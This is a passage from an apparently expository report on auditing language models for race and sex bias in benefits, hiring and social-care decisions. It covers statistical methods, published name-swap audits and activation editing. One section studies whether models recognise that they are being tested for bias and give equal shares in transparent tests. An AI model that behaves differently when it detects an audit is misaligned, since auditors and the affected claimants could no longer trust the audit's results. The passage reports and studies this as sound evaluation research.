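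The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports, so it suits a broad search for problems. Whichever correction the auditor uses must cover every comparison they ran, including those left out of the final report.

If the auditor names one main test in advance, that test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Results that are no longer significant after correction can still be useful leads. For example, if the tool seems to deny Hispanic women more often in childcare cases, the office can test that single question on new files.

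### Showing that any difference is small

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that two groups receive equal treatment. There may be no meaningful difference, or the test may be too small or noisy to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). No test can prove that a gap is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can support the claim that the gap is no larger than a chosen limit.

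The auditor first chooses the limit, such as 1 percentage point. One test then checks whether the data rule out a gap of 1 point or more in favour of the first group, and another does the same for the second group. If both succeed, the auditor can say that any gap is smaller than 1 point. Equivalently, the auditor can calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely between −1 and +1 percentage point.

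Suppose an audit has 10,000 independent pairs, with 300 favouring one group and 280 the other. The gap is 0.2 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.2 to 0.6, so the auditor can rule out a gap of 1 point. An audit of 1,000 pairs, with 30 favouring the first group and 28 the second, has the same gap, but its interval runs from −1.1 to 1.5, so the auditor cannot rule out a gap of 1 point in either direction. The difference is not significant under McNemar's test in either audit.

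The auditor should set the limit before seeing the results, because almost any audit can pass with a generous one. Young and Matthews used a limit of 1 point on a 10-point pain scale. They acknowledged that this was generous and also reported results for limits of 0.5 and 0.25 points. If a benefits office decides 10,000 appeals a year from one group, a gap of 1 percentage point could mean 100 more denials. Title VII protects individuals, so passing an equivalence test would not excuse an employer that rejected someone because of race.

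### Planting a known bias

An auditor can check that the method works by adding a bias of known size. For example, a colleague could copy the results and change enough of one group's approvals to denials to lower its approval rate by 2 percentage points. The auditor then runs the analysis without knowing which group the colleague chose. The gap should move by about 2 points against that group.

Changing the recorded decisions tests only the statistics. Rewriting the drafts also tests whether the extractor reads them correctly. The auditor could instead test the whole process by instructing the model to distrust claimants with certain names, but nobody would know in advance how large the bias should be.

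Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of four sizes in a set of medical rankings. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. The estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, but too uncertain to rule out zero. An audit like this could reliably find a large bias but might miss a small one.

The opposite check makes a comparison that should show no bias. The auditor can randomly split the white names into two groups and compare them as if they were different races. If these comparisons show significant gaps much more than 5 percent of the time, the audit contains a mistake.

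### Common errors

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it chooses the most probable fragment of text at each step. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider often processes a request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware adds up numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change the output when two fragments are almost equally probable. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a hosted model at temperature zero gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons, while three of the four models they ran on their own computer gave none.

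Gao and colleagues assumed that output at temperature zero is deterministic, so we cannot tell from their counts how many of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 discordant pairs were noise. This does not undermine their main result, because noise should not favour white names.

Using temperature zero only for the audit is also a mistake. Suppose a name lowers the chance of approval from 51 to 49 percent. At the office's normal settings, this changes the decision for about 2 claimants in 100. At temperature zero, the same shift could turn every approval of that file into a denial. Some reasoning models accept only their default temperature, as Ul Haq and colleagues found with GPT-6 models.

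Another error is to compare groups that had different files. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in one part of their study, and candidates with Black names then appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the schedule that assigned the names had paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. Before looking at the results, an auditor should count how often each base file appears under each group's names.

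Statistical significance is also easy to confuse with importance. In an audit of a million independent pairs with 5.8 percent discordant, a gap of 0.05 percentage points would be significant, though it amounts to one decision in 2,000. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was about one decision in 47. Along with the p-value, the auditor should report the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of people it could affect each year.

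The most dangerous error may be treating a small test that finds no disparity as proof that a tool is fair. An office that tested GPT-3.5-turbo with only 200 of these pairs would have had about 12 discordant pairs and missed the 2.12-point gap roughly three times out of four. Even if the test had found identical approval rates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would have run from about −3.3 to +3.3 points.

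## Reading the published name-swap audits and why they disagree

Some name-swap audits have found that language models favour white applicants, others that they favour Black applicants, and others no difference. Two audits got opposite results for GPT-3.5. An office choosing a tool may see any of these studies in a vendor's sales material, so it needs to know which differences in the results come from the models and which from how the researchers ran the tests.

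### Early audits that pointed both ways

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 yes-or-no decisions, including whether to grant welfare benefits and approve public housing. Some versions of the prompts stated the person's race and sex, and others only suggested them with a name. When race and sex were stated, Claude was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and non-white people than for white men. When only a name suggested them, the advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black people was not statistically significant. Every version gave an age, and Claude was less likely to answer yes for people over 60.

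Some of the scenarios were faulty. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reused the set but excluded five scenarios. In two of the five, "yes" was the worse answer for the person, including one that asked whether to suspend someone's account permanently. Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70 scenarios.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and an interview transcript, and made eight versions of each to cover four races and two sexes. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. To test whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the district's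 diversity, the researchers replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, but the pattern remained.

Other audits from this period found penalties. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, in *What's in a Name?* (2024), asked models for advice about named people and found that it was less favourable for names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favourable for names associated with Black women. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists three more audits that found penalties and two with mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, by Nghiem and colleagues (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women's names when choosing among candidates, but offered women lower salaries when asked about one candidate at a time.

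### Differences between older and newer models

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that developers have changed how they train models. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models for a one-word decision on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but those gaps were not significant after correction for testing 14 models.

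The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that a separate study by Rozado, covering 22 models and 70 professions, found that nearly all the models preferred women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change comes from post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. But a single model is weak evidence about a whole generation. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, tended to favour women and minorities, and GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants in the Texas teaching applications, although the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

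The approval rate may matter too. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of the candidates in Gao and colleagues' audit, more than any other model. Because it rejected so few, the 2-point gap meant that it turned down candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

Newer models are not steadily becoming more neutral either. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. GLM-5.1, released a month later, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, which is still disparate treatment.

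### Results from late 2026

Ul Haq and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol by adding one line to the top of each of 572 CVs, giving either a name or an explicit trait such as "Ethnicity: Asian". Neither model scored any group significantly differently from the reference group. The largest average difference was 0.33 points out of 100.

Shortlists changed much more, but they also changed when the researchers reran the same CVs. Adding a line pushed 24.5 to 50 percent of GPT-6 Luna's top-five candidates off the shortlist, depending on the group and signal, while rerunning unchanged CVs displaced 29.6 percent. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the added line displaced 3.7 to 14.8 percent, compared with 18.3 percent for reruns.

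The two kinds of change are not fully comparable. When the researchers edited one CV, they kept every other candidate's score fixed, but a rerun gave all the candidates new scores. Reruns therefore had more chances to change the shortlist, so the comparison could hide a modest effect of names.

Random variation between runs can hide an effect. Another model in the audit, JEV, which chooses among fixed answers and writes no text, scored CVs with Black names 0.24 points higher than those with white names. This gap was statistically significant because JEV's scores for an unchanged CV varied by only about half a point between runs. GPT-6 Luna scored CVs with Hispanic names 0.32 points higher, but this larger gap was not significant because its scores varied by about four points. The audit also used only two names for most groups, so even a significant gap might reflect a particular name rather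 than the group.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent open-weight models, which others can download and run, using Indian job descriptions. They made 80 versions of each CV, half with surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes. They found that the surnames had no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting.

Individual scores could still differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened IT CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But Roy and colleagues chose such examples from thousands of comparisons after seeing the results, and other examples favoured the protected group.

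In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on pain treatment, using both names and explicit labels in their larger study. None of that study's 1,386 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. This is good evidence that pain ratings were similar across groups, but weaker evidence about opioid decisions, where the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Results varied much more with the choice of model and settings. The white male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration.

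### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk proposed that audits disagree because they give models different tasks. To test this, Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, varied the claimants' names to suggest four races and two sexes, and ran the appeals through 14 models. The models rated appeals one at a time, ranked several together, and divided $10,000 among a group of claimants.

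When the models rated claimants one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked claimants together, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below white claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below white claimants, though this difference could be due to chance, and there was no effect for Black claimants.

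The same models can therefore produce an advantage in one format and a penalty in another. However, the difference in format does not explain most of the earlier disagreement. In Lukk's list, the four audits that found penalties and the two that found advantages all had models assess one person at a time.

When the models divided money, the results depended on how obvious the test was. In transparent tests, the appeals in a group differed only in the name, and the typical model always gave everyone an equal share. In disguised tests, the claimants' stories also differed, and the typical model divided the money equally in only 2 percent of the tests for race. The average gap between white claimants and other groups was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. For sex, the gaps were $25 and $102.

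With four claimants, an equal share is $2,500, so $121 is about 5 percent of it. Part of this gap may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gaps, so random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Disguised tests leave far more room for random differences than equal shares, which leave none. The figures show that transparent tests can miss disparities, but not that real bias is three times larger when the test is disguised.

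### Looking for the reversal in other decisions

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the change of direction between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

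In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. A gap as large as 1 point is therefore unlikely under these prompts.

For ratings and rankings, the researchers used equivalence tests with limits taken from Lukk's results. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than white applicants, and the data ruled out an advantage above 0.084 points, just under the limit of 0.090. Black applicants may therefore have a small rating advantage, about half the size Lukk found.

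Vohra and Ravikiran's first set of rankings was too small to be informative, so they collected 3,000 more for hiring. The combined data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, below the limit of 0.067. They disclosed that they decided to collect the additional rankings after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty as small as Lukk's could have gone unnoticed.

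The groups in the ranking test also don't match. The 0.067 limit comes from a penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the extra rankings gave a precise null result for Black applicants, whom Lukk's models had not penalised in rankings. The hiring results for Asian applicants were also null but much less precise. The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest.

The response format may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied ranks, while earlier ranking audits forced models to put equal candidates in order, which could reveal a preference that a tie would hide. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's charity appeals on their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

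### Whether models recognise an audit

Lukk gives three possible reasons for the equal shares in transparent tests. The models may infer that someone is testing them for bias. The prompts may simply resemble bias tests in the models' training data. Or equal shares may be the right answer when claimants have equal needs.

As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of the same application with names from the same group, changing only a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all the candidates every time, just as they did when the names suggested different races. Equal treatment of identical files is therefore not a special response to race. Lukk had found almost no equal shares when claimants differed in why they needed help, but that difference can be relevant to who should get it.

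The researchers then asked the models, in a new session, what each request was for. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the listed options, the models chose it for every transparent racial comparison and 70 percent of disguised ones. But they also chose it for 74 percent of disguised lists that contained no racial comparison, so listing the option seems to have prompted many of these answers.

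When the models answered in their own words, they described 89 percent of transparent comparisons, 2 percent of disguised comparisons, and no single applications as fairness or bias tests. This is reassuring for an audit that runs each version in a separate session, since a model that sees only one file has no near-copy to compare it with. But a model's later description of a request is only indirect evidence of what influenced its decision.

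Disguised tests need balancing because the claimants' stories differ as well as their names. Both studies rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often with each type of story or application.

### The effect of list order

The order of candidates can matter as much as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions in a ranking of four. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect they found, although the difference could be due to chance.

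Roy and colleagues found the opposite order effect in four other models, which favoured candidates later in the list. Two of those models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the better of two CVs less than half the time when it came first. An auditor therefore cannot correct for position by assuming that models always favour the top of a list.

The usual solution is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as Tan and colleagues did. This stops position from distorting the audit, but position still affects the tool's decisions. If an office lists candidates alphabetically, a position effect could help groups whose surnames tend to fall at one end of the alphabet. The auditor should also test the order that the office uses.

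### What realistic context did to the results

Most audits use short, generic prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts closer to what an employer might write. They took 111 real IT CVs, changed the names to suggest race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a basic reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

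With a simple prompt, the race gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points in the main tests and 15 points with some individual instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

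Small changes to the prompt could remove a gap or bring it back. The commercial models showed no measurable race gap when the prompt included details about Meta and required them to write out their reasoning before deciding. The gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For that test, the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone.

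Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were responding to Meta's language about diversity, but removing only those phrases from the description left the gaps about the same. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that wording did matter when it tested job advertisements on other models and stated candidates' race explicitly. Inclusive language led some models to favour candidates who were not white, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them.

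### Why anti-bias instructions failed

Even with an anti-bias instruction to ignore race, the information is still in the file and can affect the model's calculation. Other parts of the prompt can change how well the instruction works. Karvonen and Marks found no reliable way to predict which combinations would produce a gap, and did not establish why the company details had this effect. Their main tests all included an anti-bias instruction, so those tests cannot show whether the instruction itself pushed the models towards Black and female candidates.

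This helps explain why earlier results on instructions were mixed. Tamkin and colleagues removed most of the gaps in Claude 2.0 by telling it that discrimination is illegal or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, but the gaps persisted. An office that adds such an instruction should test it within the complete prompt its staff use, and retest it whenever the prompt changes.

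The study is limited to CVs from one occupation, usually without a detailed job description, and to models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may handle the added context better. But Vohra and Ravikiran's null results come from minimal prompts, so those results do not show what the newer models would do with an employer's full instructions.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents every text fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers used the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues to find how activations differ between groups:

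1. Run the model on texts about Black people and texts about white people, and calculate the average activation for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to race.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model processes a real CV, move every activation to that midpoint and leave the rest of it unchanged.

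The researchers found a direction for sex in the same way. For one direction, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The original activation is v, and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. The term v·u is the activation's value along that direction, and b is the midpoint. The edit sets this value to b, whatever the CV suggested about the candidate.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1 point. When the CVs had no names but mentioned a college, the unedited models favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those affiliated with Georgetown and Emory. The edit also worked in this test, which suggests that it affected the inferred trait as well as the response to specific names.

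The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points. A simpler version that set the activation to zero along the direction badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

To make this edit, an office needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally give customers. The researchers tested only for differences between Black and white candidates and between men and women, so an office would need new directions and new tests for traits such as age or disability. The edit applies the same operation to every file, which makes it legally more like removing names than giving one group extra points.

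A model can make equal decisions across racial groups and still represent race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no racial gap in open-weight models' mortgage decisions, but they could change many of those decisions by strengthening the models' internal signals of race.

### The main audits compared

The sizes in this table use different scales, so they are not directly comparable. "Single" means the model assessed one person at a time.

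| Study | Task | Format | Models | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 70 varied decisions | Single, yes or no | Claude 2.0 | Favoured women and most minority groups, slightly with names and more with stated traits |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Teaching applications | Single, score of 1 to 5 | 8 | Moderately favoured women and minorities |
| *What's in a Name?* | Advice about named people | Single | 6 | Penalised women and minorities, especially Black women |
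| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decisions with company details | Single, yes or no | Commercial and open-weight models | Favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Entry-level job applications | Single, yes or no | 14 | The 2023 model favoured white names by 2.12 points; later models ranged from no significant gap to 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Lukk | Charity appeals | Single, score of 1 to 5 | 14 | Favoured minorities by 0.05 to 0.09 points |
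| Lukk | Charity appeals | Ranked together | 14 | Penalised Asian claimants by 0.067 positions |
| Lukk | Charity appeals | Dividing $10,000 | 14 | Average race gap of $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised tests, regardless of direction |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending and triage | Ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings | 5 | No gap survived correction |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | CV screening | Single, score of 0 to 100 | GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | No significant gap; largest average difference 0.33 points |
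| Roy and colleagues | CV screening in India | Single, score of 0 to 100 | 4 | No significant overall gap by surname group |
| Young and Matthews | Pain treatment | Single | 17 | No gap survived correction in the larger study; opioid results less precise |

### From hiring to casework

There is little direct evidence on benefits decisions. Only a few of the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues concern public benefits or housing, and each is about a paragraph long. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits, but it signals identity through the way a user writes, so it tests advice to people asking about their own eligibility rather than decisions drafted for an official. Some of Lukk's appeals come from people who cannot pay their rent, but they ask for charity, and no statute determines who should receive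 it.

The single-file, yes-or-no results are the closest match for an appeals office, because a referee usually decides whether one claimant meets a legal test. Ranking results matter more for services that have to prioritise people, such as housing for homeless households. Even the closest hiring audits differ from casework, because in most of them the model gave only a single word or number. A tool like Nevada's drafts a whole decision, and a name could affect any stage of it.

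A benefits office cannot predict from the hiring studies which group its tool will favour, or by how much, so it should test its own tool for gaps in both directions. An agency's instructions and policy manual could change the results as much as the company details did in Karvonen and Marks' tests, but nobody can tell from the hiring results whether they will.

Lukk's results on the causes of need may be more relevant to casework than the results on names. On average, models gave claimants $469 more when their hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than when it came from their own choice, such as quitting to look for better work. Claimants whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, received another $691 less, but those who had sought treatment received $795 more than those who had not. These differences were several times larger than the gaps by race or sex.

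In an unemployment appeal, the cause of the job loss is often the legal issue. In the housekeeper's case, a draft could say that she "chose to leave" or that she "could not find childcare for the new shift". If her name affected which description the model used, her name could influence the decision much more than the small direct effects in these audits suggest.

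## Comparing how drafts describe people

A model can make the same recommendation for two versions of a case file but describe the claimant very differently in each draft. One draft may leave out a need that the other mentions, use milder words for the same impairment, or present evidence as merely the claimant's assertion where the other presents it as fact. An audit that records only recommendations would count these pairs as equal treatment. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns of this problem in medicine, where a model may give two patients the same answer but add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle or perception of pain.

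Descriptions of people can influence later decisions. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on medical notes with and without stigmatising language, and all nine tended to recommend less intensive treatment when the notes contained it. The study cites earlier research that found a similar bias in clinicians.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of difference. Inclusion bias means summaries mention different things for different groups, such as a man's falls but not a woman's. Linguistic bias means they mention the same things in different words, such as "serious falls" for him and "mobility issues" for her. An office could reduce inclusion bias by giving the model a list of facts that every summary must cover, but the model could still describe those facts in weaker terms for some people.

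### Summaries of English social care records

More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, though it is unclear which models, according to the London School of Economics press release *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities about AI transcription tools. It called current approaches to evaluating the tools "limited and light-touch", as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

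Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested four models on real records from a London council, where social workers had written short descriptions of older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected descriptions of 200 to 500 words from the records of 3,046 people, excluding longer ones because they exceeded the computer's memory. Rickman also removed near-duplicates and descriptions that would not be comparable if the person's sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

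Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each description and wrote a second version with the person's sex changed. Software then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, not counting gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. Rickman dropped pairs that failed, leaving 617, of which 361 were originally about women.

The four models were BART and T5, from 2019, and Llama 3 and Gemma, from 2024. Each summarised both versions of every record under six length settings, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. LSE's press release mistakenly gives this as the number of pairs, which was 14,808.

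Rickman compiled lists of words for four themes and counted how often each model used those words. They appeared equally often in the male and female source texts, so any consistent difference in the summaries came from the model.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
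| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used significantly more words about physical health, mental health and appearance for men. The gap in physical health is about one extra word per five or six summaries. The test for these totals treats each word as independent, even though summaries of the same record share many words, so it probably makes the gaps look more certain than they are. Llama 3 showed no significant differences in themes, individual words or sentiment.

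Gemma's summaries also used different words for men and women with the same needs. "Disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Despite" was more common for women, often in sentences about how well they managed despite their impairments. Rickman reported individual words only if they also passed a test that accounted for which record each summary came from.

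In one pair, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It described the same person, with the sex changed, as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, it named a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid, but referred to the same conditions in a woman as "subsequent health complications". Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often such large differences occur.

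To check whether Gemma was leaving out women's conditions or inventing men's, Rickman searched every model's summaries for 54 medical terms. The search found only 18 cases where a summary used a term that was not in its source, so invented diagnoses cannot explain most of the difference. Gemma mainly left out or obscured details about women.

Some potentially harmful differences were too rare for a statistical test to detect. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", and left this out of the matching man's summary. That statement alone could affect how a social worker handles her case.

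### Newer models and longer texts

Gemma and Llama 3 were small models even in 2024, and current models are much stronger. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with current models. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) at NHS England released hospital notes for 70 invented patients, with roughly 20 to 50 notes each. A repeat could use these notes to test models on much longer records than Rickman's.

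Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, tested three other small models on interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described their lives. The passages averaged about 3,500 words, so they are closer to a hearing transcript than Rickman's texts are. When the researchers added a sentence identifying the speaker as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his core values.

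Psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews and checked their summaries. They noticed that models often omitted or played down serious events, including a brother's death and childhood sexual abuse. In a benefits case, omitting abuse could remove the reason a claimant quit a job. One summary turned a Black interviewee's account of having few positive interactions with white people into a "hatred for white people". The reviewers' ratings agreed only moderately, and their comments do not establish that omissions were more common for one group.

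A good result on one kind of text may not apply to another. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

### Why sentiment tools and model judges can mislead

Rickman began with three tools that score sentiment, or how positive or negative a sentence sounds. Before using them on the summaries, Rickman ran them on the source texts, which differed only in the person's sex. One of them, based on the DistilBERT model, gave the male and female versions significantly different scores. Any gap it found in the summaries could have come from the tool itself, so Rickman stopped using it.

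The other two tools, Regard and SiEBERT, passed this check, but their scores barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. As summaries got longer, Regard's scores became more positive and SiEBERT's more negative. Neither tool was trained on care records.

Both tools rated Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive than its summaries of men, probably because the women's summaries included less about health problems. Including less about these problems could lead to women receiving less care. Without the word counts, an auditor might have concluded that Gemma favoured women.

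The method can also change which model looks fairest. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models for bias about nationality. Llama 3.1 8B came last when tested with multiple-choice questions, third when scored on sentiment and second when another model judged its answers.

Model judges can respond to details that should not matter. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models texts about two people, each with a question that invited a stereotype. The models had to decide which person, if either, the text supported as the answer. The researchers then added typos or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, without changing the meaning. At realistic levels of this noise, GPT-5.4 changed its answer for about 2 percent of texts, and Llama 3.1 8B for up to 12 percent. Overall, the judges were more likely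 to switch from a neutral answer to choosing a person than the other way round.

One version added informal spellings and words such as "lah", "yaar" and "abi", which are common in Singaporean, Indian and West African English. This changed 12 percent of Llama's answers. If a draft quotes a claimant's testimony word for word, a weak judge might therefore find more bias in drafts about people who speak certain varieties of English, even if the drafts treat everyone alike.

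*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges scored the same text differently when only the label in its filename changed. An auditor should therefore name files with random codes rather than claimants' names. Poulett and colleagues note that judges may also favour longer texts and the first text in a pair.

Model judges are safer to use with narrow questions. A person can easily check the answer to "Does this draft mention that the claimant asked for day shifts?", whereas the answer to "Is this draft biased?" depends on what the model counts as bias.

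### CV summaries that keep the facts but change the evaluation

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined facts and evaluation separately in 982,656 CV summaries. They built 1,073 CVs from standard US job descriptions and matched them to real job postings. They made eight versions of each CV, with a name suggesting each combination of four races and two sexes. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and a later version of Gemma, wrote three sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth about how well it fitted the job. They ran every version twice to measure how much the summaries varied by chance.

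The facts stayed largely the same. The mix of work described in the summaries shifted by less than 2 percentage points between names. Average sentiment differed by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a sentiment tool would have detected almost no difference.

The evaluative sentence varied more, mostly in a small share of cases. The researchers scored its subjectivity and its agency, meaning how far it presented the applicant as someone who takes initiative. They counted a change as large if it was bigger than 95 percent of the changes between identical runs. In the three open-weight models, changing the name produced large changes more often than rerunning the same CV did. In GPT-4o-mini, the variation stayed close to that between identical runs.

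For one chief executive job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". It listed "staff management" for an applicant with a Black man's name. The agency scores for the full sentences were 0.08 and 0.90, yet many recruiters would barely notice the difference. A large gap in wording scores doesn't necessarily mean that the descriptions differ much in meaning.

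To see whether the wording could affect hiring, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows how often two versions of the same application fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. Gemma wrote all the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
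| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the original CVs, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentence, those differences almost disappeared, but changing the name moved more applicants across the pass mark. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability, meaning that names change outcomes without consistently favouring any group.

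Scores based on the whole summary were much more stable than scores based on the evaluative sentence alone. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, they were even slightly more stable than scores based on the original CV. The risk was concentrated in the tenth of cases where the agency of the evaluative sentence varied most. In 15.2 percent of these cases, the whole summary's highest and lowest scores under the eight names differed by at least 2 points, compared with 7.2 percent for the CV. No human recruiters took part, so the simulation does not show how people would respond to the same wording.

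### Whether symmetric instability is disparate treatment

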